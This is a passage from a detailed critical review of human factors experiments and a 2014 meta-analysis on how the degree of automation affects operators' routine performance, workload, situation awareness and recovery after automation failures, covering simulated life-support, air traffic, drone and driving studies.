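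A later experiment came closer to the predicted trade-off. In *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000), Kaber, Onal and Endsley simulated a remotely controlled robot. Higher levels of automation improved performance and reduced workload in normal operation. But people who had worked at those levels were less aware of some problem states, and they reacted more slowly and performed worse when the automation failed.

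### Where the spare attention goes

Endsley attributes the mixed results for situation awareness to differences in what else people have to do. People with no other task can use the attention that automation frees to follow the automated task, so their awareness may rise. Awareness falls, as forecast, only if a competing task takes up that attention. This would explain the 1999 result, because those students had no other task.

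Kaber and Endsley (2004) added a second task in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe the same experiment and describes its set-up in more detail. Thirty people worked on a dynamic control task while also monitoring a gauge. The researchers compared five levels from the 1999 scale (3, 4, 6, 9 and 10) and switched the automation on for 20, 40 or 60% of the time. They included fully manual and fully automated control for comparison.

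When people also had to watch the gauge, their situation awareness was best at intermediate levels of automation. The highest levels no longer had the advantage they had in 1999, as Endsley's explanation would predict. People also monitored the gauge better when automation ran the main task more of the time, which is fairly direct evidence that they moved spare attention to the gauge.

If the gauge drew attention away from the main task, as the explanation holds, running the automation for longer should have reduced awareness of that task. But according to the dissertation, the share of automated time had little effect on awareness compared with the level of automation. Better awareness also did not lead to better performance or lower workload. People performed best on the main task at level 3, the lowest level in the experiment.

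Comparing the 1999 and 2004 experiments is also a weak test of Endsley's explanation, because the later experiment added both the gauge and the alternation between manual and automated control. A proper test would give some people a low level of automation and others a high level, and give half of each group a second task. If the explanation is right, awareness at the high level should be relatively good among people with one task and relatively poor among people with two. Neither experiment included all four groups.

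### A life-support system and three aids

Manzey and colleagues ran a more complete test of the trade-off, in which every participant had competing tasks. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which ran by itself until a valve or sensor failed. The students then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

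Fourteen students worked without help, and three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. The diagnosis aid named the fault. The advice aid named it and listed what to do. The action aid did both and, once the student approved, carried out the steps. After a 4.5-hour training session, the students returned on another day for five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids operated in between. Near the end of the fourth block, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for an additional fault.

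| Outcome | Diagnosis aid | Advice aid | Action aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault with the aid working | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range during faults, with the aid working | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of oxygen by hand, last block against first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

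When the aids worked, the results matched the predictions. Students with the action aid performed best, had the largest drop in workload, and quickly became better at recording carbon dioxide. They also identified faults sooner. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so these students must have accepted the diagnosis sooner. They spent less time checking it than students with the diagnosis aid did, and for the most complicated faults they tended to skip the control actions they needed to be sure of the cause.

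The evidence of harm after the aids stopped is much weaker. Students from all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately in the last block as in the first, and faster. Only control of the oxygen level suffered, and only in the action-aid group. Manzey and colleagues pooled the other two groups to establish this difference statistically, and they called the evidence weak. Only the action aid had stabilised the system for its users, so they had missed the practice that the others got. The result is therefore consistent with people failing to improve at a step they no longer perform, without any general loss of understanding.

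The wrong diagnosis did far more damage, misleading 18 of the 42 students with an aid, while only one of the 14 without an aid misidentified the same fault. But the number of errors did not increase with the degree of automation, and the action-aid group made the fewest. With groups of 14, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about as large as 40% against 88%, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the degree of automation.

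Eleven of the 18 misled students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggested that the misled students had looked without taking in what they saw. Most of the misled students would have seemed vigilant in a log of which displays they had opened.

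Other experiments on similar questions gave different answers. When Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave people wrong advice in a simulated command-and-control task, accuracy fell most with an aid that recommended a single best decision. Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) that used essentially the same life-support task. People recovered better after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only gave advice.

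The veto may explain the difference. People had a fixed interval before the computer acted, and they used it to check the diagnosis. Manzey's action aid waited for approval, so students could start the repair sooner by approving quickly. Acting unless vetoed ranks a step above acting with approval on the original ten-level scale, yet it seems to have kept people more involved. A small design choice like this can plausibly affect involvement more than a step up the scale does, although Manzey and colleagues cautioned that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the 2002 result hard to interpret.

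### Tests since the 2018 exchange

Shayne Loft and his colleagues at the University of Western Australia have tested the trade-off in several experiments. In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2019), students tracked other vessels from a simulated submarine. Low automation gathered and analysed information, and high automation recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared or gave wrong advice.

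High automation improved performance and reduced workload compared with low automation, and it was no worse for situation awareness or later work by hand. Low automation seemed the worse option because it brought a moderate gain over no automation but impaired awareness. Both levels also made students worse at tasks the automation did not support. This fits poorly with the idea that automation frees attention for other work, since supervising it seems to have used up attention instead.

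Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, compared automation that recommended actions with automation that carried them out. Participants monitored the position and heading of vessels to classify them and mark their closest point of approach. Compared with no automation, automation that carried out actions reduced workload without harming situation awareness or return-to-manual performance. But participants who used it were less likely to notice when it made a mistake than those who received recommendations. They also classified vessels less accurately just after the mistake than participants who had worked unaided.

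The largest of these tests supports the defenders more clearly. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, randomly assigned 204 students to two versions of a simulated air traffic control task. The higher-degree system detected conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together, and moved one aircraft to another altitude. The lower-degree system highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and left the student to identify the conflicts and resolve them. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

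Students with the higher-degree system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts than students with the lower-degree system (*d* = 0.46). They resolved about as many of these conflicts and reported slightly lower workload, though the workload difference was not statistically significant. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment confirms the prediction about failure but does not test the usual explanation for it. Students with the lower-degree system had also been resolving conflicts by hand throughout, and that practice alone could have made them faster.

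Their workload measurements raise another doubt about the reason. When a student's workload rose by one point on a ten-point scale, relative to that student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. The relationship also held within the group that had the higher-degree system. This fits Endsley's emphasis on competing demands better than the common view among researchers that high automation leaves people with too little to do, so their attention drifts.

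A recent robotics experiment offers some support for one half of the trade-off, that more automation improves routine performance. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025) studied people and robots sharing a task and found that errors fell with each increase in automation. Users' engagement and experience were best at moderate levels, and users felt more in control with some assistance than with none. These findings give designers a reason to favour moderate automation even when nothing fails, but the experiment provides no evidence about what happens when something fails.

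Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have conceded too much about simple work, judging by these experiments individually. More automation repeatedly improves routine performance, though not on every measure. The harm to performance after a failure depends on the kind of failure and on which step people had stopped practising. Situation awareness has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Most of these experiments were too small to detect a moderate effect, so pooling many experiments could still reveal a common trend.

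### Expertise, crews and long practice

The air traffic experiment assigned students at random, so it can show that something about the higher-degree system made them slower. It doesn't show whether the system would slow professional controllers. A controller who has separated aircraft by hand for ten years is unlikely to lose the skill in an afternoon, whereas the students had spent only an hour judging pairs of aircraft, followed by about an hour of instruction and practice with the simulator.

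Long experience could also make matters worse. Over months with a system that almost never fails, people may lose skills or get out of the habit of checking it. A few hours with an aid may be too short for this to happen. Laboratory automation also fails more often, because researchers need failures to measure. This is likely to keep people on their guard, since Manzey and colleagues found in a second experiment, with 88 students, that an aid's failures affected its users more strongly than its successes did.

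Some experiments also tell participants beforehand that the automation may fail. In a driving-simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation failed without warning in every automated trial and steered towards a possible collision with a motorcycle. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. This is a reasonable way to study how drivers intervene, but it provides little evidence about drivers whose cars have behaved perfectly for a year.

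The participants in the student experiments also worked alone. In a control room or cockpit, one person may notice what another has missed, or each may assume the other is checking. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledged another simplification, that operators at work may not have to take over a task completely when automation fails. They called for studies with experts in more realistic settings.

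Kaber had planned such a study 25 years earlier. In *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (2000), a report to NASA, he described a simulator of the MD-11 airliner with five of the levels from the 1999 scale. Private pilots would first fly a re-creation of the approach to Cali, Colombia, on which an American Airlines jet had crashed in 1995. Airline pilots would then repeat the study near Atlanta's airport. Because they would already know about the crash and its causes, the Cali scenario could not show how they handled an unfamiliar problem, so Endsley's company was writing new scenarios for them.

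## The 2014 meta-analysis that pooled eighteen experiments

Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin, with Wickens and Huiyang Li, published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, on degree of automation in the journal *Human Factors* in May 2014. They pooled 18 studies and concluded that the results supported the routine-failure trade-off. Defenders of the models have relied on this meta-analysis since then, and Jamieson and Skraaning used its 18 studies as a proxy for the body of evidence. Its evidence for the benefits of automation is much stronger than its evidence for the harm after a failure.

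### Selecting and ranking the studies

The analysts searched research databases, the contents pages of human factors journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for reports that had not been commercially published. Much of the older research had compared people who had automation with people who had none, which cannot show whether more automation does more harm than less. The analysts therefore kept a study only if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 studies. One study, still in preparation at the time, appears to be the robotic-arm experiment that Li, Wickens and colleagues later published.

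Onnasch ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation, and Wickens and Manzey checked the rankings. Higher levels and later stages both counted as more automation. Working by hand was ranked 0, the least automated system 1, and so on.

The analysts wrote that none of their 18 studies compared a higher level at an earlier stage with a lower level at a later one, a pairing their rules cannot rank. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment appears to contradict this. At level 3 of their scale, the student generated all the options and the computer did all the implementing. At level 4, the student and the computer shared both jobs, so level 4 is more automated at the earlier step and less automated at the later one. Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment, also among the 18, compared the same two levels. The analysts may have followed the numbering of the original scale, but their own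 rules do not rank these two levels.

### Turning significance tests into correlations

A standard meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from different studies, such as the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and usually gives larger studies more weight. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so using this method would have meant leaving out many of the studies. The analysts instead recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. They then ranked the conditions in each study by outcome and gave the same rank to conditions that did not differ significantly.

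To compare the two rankings, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. It depends on how many pairs of conditions the two rankings put in the same order (*C*) and how many they put in opposite orders (*D*). If there are *N* pairs, and *T* of them tie on the outcome, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*)).

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and performance is significantly better only at the highest. The two lower degrees share the first two performance ranks, so each gets 1.5, and the highest gets 3. Two of the three pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one pair ties on performance, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or about .82. If no difference is significant, all three pairs tie and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The analysts entered τ as 0 in such cases.

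A zero can therefore mean that the degree of automation made no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose that more automation slows people's recovery from a failure by half a standard deviation. An experiment that compares two groups of 20 people has about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference, and an experiment with 64 people in each group has an 80% chance. With two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1. Its average over many experiments would be roughly −.3 if the experiments were small and −.8 if they were large, although the effect is the same size. A standard meta-analysis of ten of the small experiments would almost certainly detect the effect, because it would use the data from all 400 people.

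The coding can also make an effect look larger than it is. A difference of half a second counts as much as a difference of half a minute if both are statistically significant. Each study has the same weight in the average, whether it tested a dozen people or a hundred.

Including the manual condition causes a different problem. Suppose an experiment compares working by hand with two aids that improve performance equally. Two pairs of conditions are in the predicted order and the third is tied, so tau is again .82, even though the more automated aid was no better than the other. The averages therefore mix the effect of having any automation with the effect of having more of it.

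The life-support experiments from Berlin show how much this can matter. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a wrong diagnosis misled many of the students who had an aid, while only one student without an aid misidentified the same fault. The three aids did not differ significantly. The meta-analysis gives this experiment a correlation of −.71 between degree of automation and situation awareness, which is the value the formula produces when an unaided group does better than three aided groups that tie (−3/√(6 × 3)). A year earlier, Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had tested two of the same aids and also found that the type of aid made no difference to how many people followed a wrong diagnosis. Everyone in that experiment had an aid when the wrong diagnosis appeared, and its correlation for situation awareness is 0. Neither experiment found that more automated aids misled more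 people than less automated ones, yet the meta-analysis treats the first as strong evidence that a higher degree of automation reduces awareness.

### The average correlations

The analysts averaged the correlations for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction. The table gives the averages and the *p* values they published.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | *p* (one-tailed) | Individual studies |
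|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | .0005 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 | 5 negative, 2 zero, 2 positive |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +.29 | .042 | 3 positive, 5 zero |
| Return-to-manual performance on a second task | 3 | 0 | Not tested | 3 zero |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
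| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

Automation improved routine performance in three-quarters of the studies that measured it, and the average benefit is too far from zero for any single study to be responsible for it. Some of the benefit must come from comparisons with manual work, but the evidence is convincing that automation generally helps while it is working.

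The result for the second task is less clear. The average correlation is +.03 in the article's text but +.291 in its table. Three correlations of about .7 to .9 and five of zero average .29, so +.03 is probably a misprint. The analysts still advised caution because most of these studies found no relationship.

The evidence of harm after a failure comes from nine studies. Two of the correlations are positive. The analysts counted one (+.025) as no effect because it was so close to zero, and they did not mention the other (+.33) when discussing individual results. Removing the most extreme study, Reichenbach's experiment, would shrink the average correlation from −.34 to −.25 and raise the one-tailed *p* value to about .07.

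A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the *p* value. The one-tailed test is legitimate here because the forecasts came before it, but readers used to two-tailed tests might think the results are firmer than they are. In a two-tailed test, the *p* values would be about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness.

The published figures for workload are inconsistent. With 12 studies, the test statistic of −1.284 corresponds to a one-tailed *p* value of about .11, twice the value in the table. The trend, which the analysts already called weak, is therefore weaker than they reported. In two of the studies, Endsley and Kaber (1999) and Wright and Kaber (2005), workload rose strongly with the degree of automation, contrary to the forecast.

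The analysts also reported that in eight of nine studies, the correlation was more positive for routine performance than for return-to-manual performance. But Endsley and Kiris's 1995 study has no value for routine performance in the table, so the correct count seems to be seven of eight. Only four of those eight studies show a trade-off, with a positive correlation for routine performance and a negative one after a failure. In another of the seven, performance improved with the degree of automation both while the automation worked (+.82) and after it stopped (+.33).

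### Situation awareness and wrong advice

The usual explanation of the trade-off is that people recover badly because they have lost track of what the system is doing. The meta-analysis is a poor test of this because the analysts combined direct measures of situation awareness, such as questions about the system's current state, with errors that they took as signs of lost awareness. These errors included missing an event that the automation failed to report and following wrong advice.

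Following wrong advice from automation may well show that someone has lost situation awareness, but it is also a bad response to an automation failure, the kind of response that lost awareness is supposed to explain. An analysis that counts the same error as evidence of both will tend to confirm the explanation whether or not it is true. The analysts did keep their measure of return-to-manual performance separate by including only cases in which the automation stopped completely. They counted failures in which the automation kept working but gave wrong advice only towards situation awareness.

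To support the explanation, the analysts said that the two studies with the largest trade-offs, the experiment by Manzey and colleagues and the telerobot experiment that Kaber, Onal and Endsley published in 2000, also had large losses of awareness. In the published table, however, the largest trade-off is in Reichenbach's experiment, which has correlations of +1 for routine performance, −1 for return-to-manual performance and 0 for situation awareness.

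The results also cast some doubt on Endsley's suggestion that awareness falls only when a second task takes up the attention that automation frees. Three of the studies that measured awareness gave participants a single task. Awareness rose with the degree of automation in one of them (+.60) but fell in the other two (−.84 and −.63). The analysts found no sign that the number of tasks made a difference, although with so few studies they could easily have missed one.

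### The boundary between analysis and action

After calculating the averages, the analysts looked for conditions that strengthened or weakened the trade-off. They found one they considered promising. The harm seemed to increase sharply when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

Six studies compared systems on either side of this boundary. For these six, the analysts reported average correlations of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 in the full set. They attributed the difference to the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better if they produce them themselves. Someone who chooses each action should therefore understand the situation better when the automation stops.

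Only two of the six studies behind the figure of −.90 have a value for return-to-manual performance in the published table. These are the experiments by Reichenbach and by Manzey and colleagues, whose correlations of −1 and −.82 average −.91. Both experiments came from the same laboratory and used the same simulated life-support system. The four studies without a value are Crocoll and Coury (1990), Sarter and Schroeder (2001), Cummings and Mitchell (2007), and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). The correlations in the other seven studies of return-to-manual performance average −.17.

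The harm did not appear at the boundary in either experiment. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the diagnosis aid and the advice aid lie on either side of it, yet only students who had used the action aid got worse at controlling the oxygen level by hand. The harm therefore appeared one step later than the analysts proposed, when the machine began to implement actions. The correlation of −.82 reflects this pattern, because it is the value for three conditions in which the two lower degrees tie.

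Reichenbach's experiment compared an aid that gave only a diagnosis with one that also carried out the repair once the user approved. No aid recommended a repair without carrying it out, so any difference could come from selecting the actions or from implementing them. The 32 engineering students worked once during the day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake. Students with the more automated aid had considerably more trouble going back to manual work at night than during the day, and students with the diagnosis aid did not. The evidence for this pattern was borderline (*p* = .05 for the time to identify faults and *p* < .09 for control of the oxygen level). The correlation of −1 therefore seems to depend largely on how people performed when they were tired.

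The boundary has better support from studies of wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, in which pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots performed worse when either aid was wrong, especially the one that recommended a response. Rovira's study found a similar pattern in command-and-control decisions. This makes sense because a person who receives a wrong diagnosis still has to choose an action and may notice the mistake while doing so. But the Berlin experiments found no such difference between aids, and none of these results contributed to the −.90.

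This affects what designers should take from the meta-analysis. The analysts recommended that people keep some part in both selecting and implementing actions if performance after a failure is a serious concern. When automation stops completely, the evidence for keeping people involved in implementation is stronger than the evidence for keeping them involved in selection. The students in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study also recovered better after working at levels where they had helped to implement each action. The case for leaving people to select the action rests mainly on what happens when the automation gives bad advice.

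The analysts tested several other influences and found no effect of participants' expertise or the type of display. They did not conclude that good displays are unhelpful, because their analysis had little power to detect an effect. The same caution should apply to expertise, since only one of the nine studies of return-to-manual performance used experienced professionals.

### The analysts' conclusions and caveats

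The analysts wrote that the results "fairly conclusively confirm the lumberjack hypothesis" and that conventional wisdom had become "statistical wisdom". Elsewhere they were more careful, acknowledging that they had few studies and only ranks to work with, and that their coding ignored the size of effects and might have underestimated the trends. They asked readers to treat the link with situation awareness cautiously and called for more research on workload. They could not tell whether the trade-off was linear, with each step in automation having the same effect.

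They nevertheless concluded that intermediate degrees of automation are not generally best, because each increase in automation seemed to raise the risk after a failure. This does not follow from their averages. In the worked example, tau is .82 even though the whole effect comes at the second step. A negative average could come from harm at every step or from a long stretch of harmless increases followed by a sudden drop in performance.

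Jamieson and Skraaning mentioned "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method could support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness, but did not pursue them. They objected mainly that the meta-analysis did not warn readers about complex work. Even for simple work, the meta-analysis strongly supports only the benefit for routine performance. It indicates that harm after a failure is more likely than not, but does not show how large the harm is, how regularly it occurs or at which step it begins.

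### From averages to forecasts

Angelia Sebok and Wickens went further in 2017, when they described three software tools that forecast how operators will perform with a proposed design. They introduced the tools with graphs that summarized the individual studies from 2014 with straight trend lines. A straight line implies that the steps between successive degrees of automation are equal, which an ordinal scale cannot show. They also wrote that all the studies in the meta-analysis had measured performance both in normal operation and when a failure occurred, but the 2014 table has return-to-manual results for only half of them.

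The tools make their forecasts by combining ideas from the trade-off with a model of how people notice unexpected events, rather than by reading them off these lines. In that model, people take longer to notice a failure if the signal is faint, if they do not expect it, if it appears far from where they are looking, or if they are busy. These factors allow the software to predict times and rates, which a ranking of systems cannot do.

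One tool assesses flight management systems, the computers that help airline pilots plan and fly a route. Five raters used the tool to evaluate three designs: a commercial system with known problems, a newer one intended to correct earlier problems, and one that human factors specialists had designed to be less complex. Their ratings put the designs in the expected order. Three designs can be ranked in six ways, so random ranking would produce the expected order one time in six. The comparison also did not test the trade-off, because the designs differed in displays and complexity, and the raters did not observe how pilots responded to failures.

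The tool for a robotic arm, like the one used on the International Space Station, came closer to being properly tested. It is based on the assumption that as the automation does more of the work, operators look less often at the displays that would reveal a failure. Sebok and Wickens compared its predictions with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which 36 trained participants steered a simulated arm by hand, with a display of the recommended path, or with an autopilot. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but participants became worse at detecting and managing failures. The correlation between the predicted and observed responses to failure was .97.

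This result supports the trade-off, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only three conditions. For example, predictions of 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes of 1, 2 and 4 have a correlation of .98. Three pairs of unrelated numbers have a positive correlation of .97 or more about 8% of the time. The experiment is also probably not independent of the meta-analysis, which appears to include a correlation of −1 for situation awareness from the unpublished version. Sebok and Wickens described the arm as a complex, safety-critical system, but Jamieson and Skraaning cited the same experiment in connection with laboratory tasks that students can perform after a few hours' training.

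A third tool predicts how people who are multitasking cope when automation fails. In a test of the tool, participants moved the simulated arm while monitoring a life-support system like the one in the Berlin experiments. An aid helped them diagnose and repair faults until the end, when it unexpectedly gave no help. The tool predicted how long participants would take to detect and repair a fault with and without the aid, at high and low workload. The correlations between the four predictions and the four observed averages were .99 for detection and .88 for repair.

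With four pairs of unrelated numbers, a correlation of at least .99 would occur about 0.5% of the time and one of at least .88 about 6% of the time, so the result for detection is unlikely to be luck. But the experiment compared having the repair aid with losing it, not a more automated aid with a less automated one. The degree of automation varied only in the arm task, to raise or lower the workload. The forecasts could therefore be accurate even if the aid's degree of automation made no difference to how people coped without it.

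A high correlation also does not show that the predicted times are right. A tool that always predicted half the true repair time would correlate perfectly with the true times, but a designer who used it to decide how much warning operators need would allow too little. Sebok and Wickens acknowledged that nobody can fully validate a model that predicts many aspects of performance, and they advised testing the predictions that matter most to its users. For the trade-off, that would mean predicting how much longer people take to recover at several degrees of automation in a new system, and then measuring how much longer they actually take.

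### Later meta-analyses

No later meta-analysis seems to have repeated the comparison by degree of automation, and researchers still cited the 2014 results for the trade-off in the 2024 round of the dispute. Newer reviews address related questions. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partly automated and manual driving. This is much more evidence than the 12 workload studies pooled in 2014, and it casts further doubt on the idea that workload falls almost automatically when a machine takes over part of a task. However, it covers only one kind of automation, which may not reduce drivers' work much because they must keep watching the road.

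In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson reviewed experiments from 2000 to 2025 on adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as circumstances change. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These findings suggest that a designer may not have to choose a fixed degree of automation, though they do not show which fixed degree is best.

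Another synthesis, of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. That fits the usual explanation of the trade-off, but it does not show that more automation reduces awareness. Of the factors the reviewers examined, task type had the strongest association with awareness.

A conventional meta-analysis of the trade-off should now be easier than it was in 2014. Some recent experiments, including the air traffic control experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, report effect sizes. Analysts could pool these effect sizes, give larger studies more weight, and compare more automation with less, leaving out manual work. They could also analyze complete breakdowns separately from wrong advice, since the 2014 results suggest that the two may do harm at different stages of automation.

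## The few experiments with professional or military participants

Jamieson and Skraaning tabulated the four studies that, according to the 2014 meta-analysis, did not use students, and found "little empirical evidence" in the table that the forecasts hold for complex work. Among the four, Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (2009) tested aids for planning drones' routes, and Cummings and Mitchell tested aids for scheduling drones' attacks in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2007). Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots.

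The table shows how strongly each outcome rose or fell with the degree of automation, on the meta-analysis's scale from −1 to +1. A dash means the meta-analysis has no value for that outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning added a row for their own nuclear control-room experiment, which was not among the 18.

| Study | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Second task, routine | Second task, return to manual | Workload | Situation awareness |
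|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −.82 | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – | – | – | – | – |

Jamieson and Skraaning did not average these values, but the averages can be calculated from the published figures. The four correlations for routine performance average about .05, while those for the other 12 studies that measured it average about .66. Jamieson and Skraaning had presumed that leaving out the four studies would improve the forecasts for tasks that students can learn in a few hours. The forecasts do improve, with the average correlation going from .51 to .66 for routine performance and from −.29 to −.40 for situation awareness.

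The gap between .05 and .66 depends heavily on Calhoun's experiment, the only one of the 16 with a negative value. Four studies drawn at random from the 16 would average .05 or lower about 3% of the time, and every draw that low would include Calhoun's. Without it, the remaining three studies average .33, and three drawn at random from the other 15 would average that or lower about 11% of the time.

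In the table, only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment has a value for return-to-manual performance (performance after a failure) or for workload. Half of the 24 cells are blank, and ten of the 12 values are 0, perhaps only because the samples were small.

The table therefore supports the claim that nobody had shown the forecasts to hold in complex work, but not the stronger claims in Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion that the theory fails to account for behaviour in operational settings and that the evidence forms "a clear pattern over time".

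### The two drone experiments

Calhoun's six participants were military personnel, but the task was unrelated to their expertise. They supervised one or three simulated drones and planned routes at three levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) explain in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* that the experiment was meant to test whether a new simulator worked. Participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they spent time checking the suggestions of an aid that was sometimes wrong.

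The meta-analysis counts this as worse routine performance. But routine performance is meant to describe performance while the automation works properly, and these participants were slow because they had reason to suspect that it might not. Their checking is also the opposite of the inattention that usually explains the trade-off, and their slower planning may produce better plans if the checks catch errors. Checking an aid can take more time than the aid saves, which is useful for a designer to know, but this is weak evidence about how experts would perform with a reliable aid.

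Later experiments with the same simulator give a better reason to doubt that forecasts for single tasks carry over to complex work. Participants first assigned new jobs to the drones and then re-planned the routes, with low or high automation for each step. They completed both steps faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. In a more demanding version, participants also did better on several other tasks when the levels were similar. Ruff and Calhoun take this as a sign that people with mixed levels lost track of what the automation was set to do. The effect of raising one step's level depended on the other's level, the kind of interaction Jamieson and Skraaning expect in complex systems.

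The participants in the other drone experiment were closer to students than the re-tabulation suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as active-duty military personnel whose expertise overlapped with the task. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe the same 12 people as a mix of undergraduates, graduate students, officer cadets and serving officers. Nine were cadets or Air Force officers, including seven second lieutenants, a major and a lieutenant colonel. None had experience with drones beyond limited use of hobby aircraft, and they trained for about two hours.

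Each participant supervised four simulated drones with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. Everyone completed one session with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

| Level | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted periods of likely overload and recommended postponing particular targets |
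| Super active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it |

In the busier session, participants at the active level scored worst. They asked for many postponements and treated possible overloads 10 or 15 minutes away as being as likely as those in the next five. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants had become fixated on perfecting the whole schedule at the expense of what they needed to do next. Participants at the super-active level did significantly better, and about as well as those at the two lowest levels. The overall effect of automation narrowly missed significance (*p* = .076), so the meta-analysis records the effect as 0.

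In her 2024 commentary, Endsley mistakenly cited this experiment as finding that performance was worse at the super-active level, where the computer acted unless vetoed. The worst performance came from the level that made recommendations, and Mitchell and colleagues report that the super-active level did best on several measures. For example, drones at that level spent the least time waiting for attention, and the difference between levels was significant (*p* = .018). Some of that reduction was built into the design, because the computer did not have to wait for an order to fire.

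The results for wrongly destroyed targets look more like the predicted harm. Participants sometimes received text messages saying that a target was no longer to be attacked, and those at the super-active level then had to stop the computer from firing. These participants understood the current situation best, though the difference was not quite significant (*p* = .084). However, they wrongly destroyed more targets than people at the passive and active levels, which Cummings and Mitchell attributed to complacency. People at the manual level, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more of these errors than those at the two middle levels, and complacency about automated firing cannot explain that. There were only eight such errors in the experiment, and the differences between levels were not significant.

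### The controllers and the pilots

Metzger and Parasuraman's participants were fully qualified controllers who handle aircraft between airports. They worked in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, and controllers intervene only if aircraft get too close. The controllers were experts, but this version of their job was unfamiliar. An aid that detected conflicts improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it. Endsley reports 20 controllers and *p* values of .01 for the benefit and .14 for the harm.

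The row of zeros is hard to reconcile with these results. The meta-analysis ranked manual work below any automation, so a significant benefit from the aid should have produced a positive correlation for routine performance. The analysts may have combined several measures that gave conflicting results. If they had entered +1, the average for the four studies would be about .30 instead of .05. The experiment also seems to have compared having an aid with having none, which is the kind of comparison the analysts meant to exclude.

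The 0 for situation awareness is also puzzling, because Endsley wrote that the experiment did not measure it. Metzger and Parasuraman described their study as one of performance and mental workload, which supports her. But the analysts also counted some errors as signs of lost awareness, so they may have inferred the 0 from the missed conflict. If they also used that conflict to measure return-to-manual performance, the row's six zeros represent fewer than six independent results.

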